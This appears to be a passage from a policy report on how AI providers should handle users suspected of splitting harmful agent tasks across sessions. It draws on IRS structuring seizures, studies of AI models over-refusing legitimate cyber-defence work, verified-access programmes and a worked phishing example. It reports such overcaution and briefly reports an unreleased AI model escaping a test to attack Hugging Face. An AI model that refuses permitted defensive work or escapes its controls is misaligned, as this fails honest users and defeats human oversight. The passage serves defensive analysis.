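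Asking the user for verification works best together with a delay, because otherwise the agent can finish the harmful step before the user answers. The request must also ask for evidence that would resolve the specific doubt. For example, a passport confirms who the user is, but not that a company agreed to a security test.

Refusing a request is quick, but an attacker can reword it or try another account, and retries greatly improved attackers' chances in Sun and colleagues' simulation. Suspending an account stops further attempts from that account. But it hurts an innocent user with one account, who must wait for an appeal, more than an attacker with fifty, who can continue from the others. A provider should therefore suspend on weak evidence only when the possible harm is extreme, and otherwise wait until someone has reviewed the case.

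### Seizing the money before asking questions

The US tax service's structuring cases show what can happen when officials take a severe step because of a pattern of transactions. Under the structuring law, the government can prosecute the person and also take the money involved, using civil forfeiture, which requires no criminal conviction. From fiscal 2012 to 2015, the tax service's investigators used civil forfeiture to seize assets worth $130.6 million in 649 investigations based mainly on structuring, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who audits the tax service.

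TIGTA reviewed a sample of these investigations. In 231 of them, the money came from a legal source and the auditors identified no tax offence. These made up 83 per cent of the sample, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2017), while only 9.4 per cent involved illegal activity or illegally earned money. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases, an average of about $74,000 each. Most of the people whose legally earned money was seized ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

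Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to justify the seizures, and in most cases they interviewed the owners only afterwards. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, but in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators considered the explanations. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a deal over the money.

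Splitting legally earned cash to avoid a report is still a crime, and some of the owners in the 83 per cent had probably done it, so the figure is not a false positive rate for structuring. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the head of the tax service's criminal investigators replied that the programme had never broken the law, which doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal sources. TIGTA had objected that the programme existed to disrupt criminal enterprises but had mostly taken money from people who weren't running one. An AI provider could make the same mistake with an evasion rule if it closed the accounts of people who divided their work but had no harmful goal.

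In October 2014, the tax service stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with such seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and they dropped to 22 the next year. TIGTA recommended returning money from cases without illegal activity.

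Members of Congress wanted a limit that the tax service couldn't reverse. They reintroduced the RESPECT Act in April 2017, days after the audit, as Money Laundering Watch (2017) reported. Congress adopted the bill's main limits in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The tax service can now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. Owners can also get a prompt court hearing after a seizure.

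### Security workers who can't get help

For AI agents, the best evidence on wrongly blocked users comes from computer security, where defenders use much the same words and tools as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. They refused 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8 per cent of requests to harden systems (make them more difficult to attack).

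The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so the statement seems to have caused much of the difference. Distrusting it is somewhat reasonable, because attackers often make the same claim. But this leaves an honest defender who explains the situation worse off than one who says nothing.

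These rates may be too high for current models, and they include vague answers as well as outright refusals. They also measure how models respond to single requests, not how often a stateful monitor flags a user. Such a monitor could wrongly flag fewer defenders if it used their history as context, or more if it added up weeks of legitimate work with attack tools.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that blocking requests can slow an emergency response. The company's responders sent the attack logs to leading commercial models. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own computers. In a later analysis, Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response, though neither company says by how much. The attacker turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model that had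 escaped from a test, with its safeguards deliberately removed.

Talos calls such delays a "safety penalty" that affects defenders but not attackers. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse work and to have another model ready. Few organisations could switch as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models. Its experience is a single case and doesn't show how often defenders are stuck. Hugging Face also says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

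Providers have faced political pressure both to tighten their safeguards and to loosen them. In June 2026, the Trump administration blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get around one model's cyber safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). A month later, David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, cited the Hugging Face case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. A provider that responds to each complaint by moving a single threshold for all users will alternate between missing more harmful plans and blocking more legitimate work.

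### Verified access

AI providers have begun to loosen safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this to how banks check their customers, looking more closely at riskier ones. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels.

| Level | Work covered | Who can apply | Main requirements |
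|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Proof of identity, a description of the work, secure sign-in |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test security | Organisations only | Also professional evidence, background checks and controlled devices |
| Specialized | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |

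Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. Either wait could be too long for a company that applies after an intrusion has begun. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. Some safeguards remain at every level.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI says individuals must be adults, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. They can apply only for the lower level, which doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

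The programmes help established companies most. The student from the earlier example, who practises attacks on a home network, can't join either provider's higher level as an individual. A new one-person testing firm may also be turned down, because Anthropic requires firms without an accreditation or a public record of finding flaws to have been registered for at least a year and to have two certified testers. Anthropic says it is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it may reject applicants because of the country they operate in. Some of these limits reduce real risks, but they also exclude honest people whose work looks the same as that of approved users.

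Verification also doesn't show whether a particular test is authorised. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it doesn't ask applicants for the list of targets and dates suggested earlier. A testing firm needs separate approval before using its access for clients.

Mistakes in these programmes can be hard for users to understand. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a verified user describes losing access to Daybreak after one day without explanation. OpenAI says elsewhere that it removed access from some individual accounts while correcting a fault in its verification process, and has apologised. Those users had already handed over their documents and weren't responsible for the error.

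### What to tell a flagged user

Explaining a refusal lets an innocent user correct a mistake, but it may also show an attacker what to change. One alternative is to make the agent less capable without telling the user. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with its Fable 5 model, for requests about advanced AI development. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and said that users would see when a weaker model took over, and that software developers would receive a reason for a refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

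Those requests were not necessarily part of an attack, but the same problem would arise with decomposed plans. An attacker with several accounts might detect the provider's intervention by sending the same request from each and comparing the answers, while an innocent user with one account may rely on poor work without knowing that the provider has intervened.

The provider can tell users enough to respond without revealing how the monitor works. A user needs to know that the provider has stopped an action, which rule the action may break, and how to contest the decision. Innocent users rarely need to know which session raised the score or how far the score was above the threshold, and these details would help an attacker most.

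Telling users that they are being watched more closely, however, would warn an attacker before the provider had found the other accounts in a campaign. The provider could describe such monitoring in its general policy and keep individual cases secret for a limited time. If it closes an account, it should describe the activity and the dates in enough detail for the user to respond. Someone other than the original reviewer should then consider the response, since TIGTA's audit shows that an explanation helps little when officials ignore it.

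### One ambiguous alert

Suppose a user has had a paid account for three months. In separate sessions over two weeks, the agent has built a copy of a named company's login page, found hosting for it and written an email about expiring passwords. The user now asks the agent to send the email to 40 of the company's employees. The user says this is an authorised test but has not joined a verified-access programme.

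Software holds the emails, and a reviewer reads the history. There is no contract in it, but nor is there any sign of what the user would do with stolen passwords. The reviewer puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. If *p* is that chance, *H* the damage from an attack, *s* the share of the damage that a response prevents, and *c* its cost to an innocent user, then:

expected cost = *p*(1 − *s*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*c*

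The figures below are invented, and *H* is set at $50,000. No response prevents all of the damage, because the user already has the page and the text and could send the emails another way.

| Response | Damage prevented | Cost to an innocent user | Expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Send the emails and watch closely | 0% | $0 | $10,000 |
| Keep holding the emails and ask for proof | 60% | $300 | $4,240 |
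| Refuse to send the emails | 60% | $1,500 | $5,200 |
| Suspend the account | 70% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Holding the emails has the lowest expected loss, followed by sending them and then suspension. The reviewer's estimate of the chance of an attack doesn't have to be precise. With these figures, holding the emails is better than sending them if that chance is above about 1 per cent, and better than suspension if it is below 66 per cent.

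The provider tells the user that it has held the emails because they ask another company's staff for passwords, and asks who at that company approved the test. It does not mention the score or the earlier sessions. The reviewer then calls the company on a number from its official website, because an attacker could supply a false contact.

Suppose 90 per cent of genuine testers can get the company to confirm the test within a day, compared with 2 per cent of attackers. If the company confirms it, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.6 per cent, and the reviewer releases the emails. The reviewer also records the client and dates so the same work doesn't raise another alert the next day.

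If no confirmation arrives, the chance that the user is malicious rises to about 71 per cent, and suspending the account becomes a slightly better choice than continuing to hold the emails. But 29 per cent of the users in this position would be innocent, and the confirmation might be missing because their contact was on holiday. The reviewer could reasonably wait another day if the company hasn't answered. If the company says that it never agreed to a test, the reviewer should suspend the account, warn the company about the copied page and look for linked accounts.
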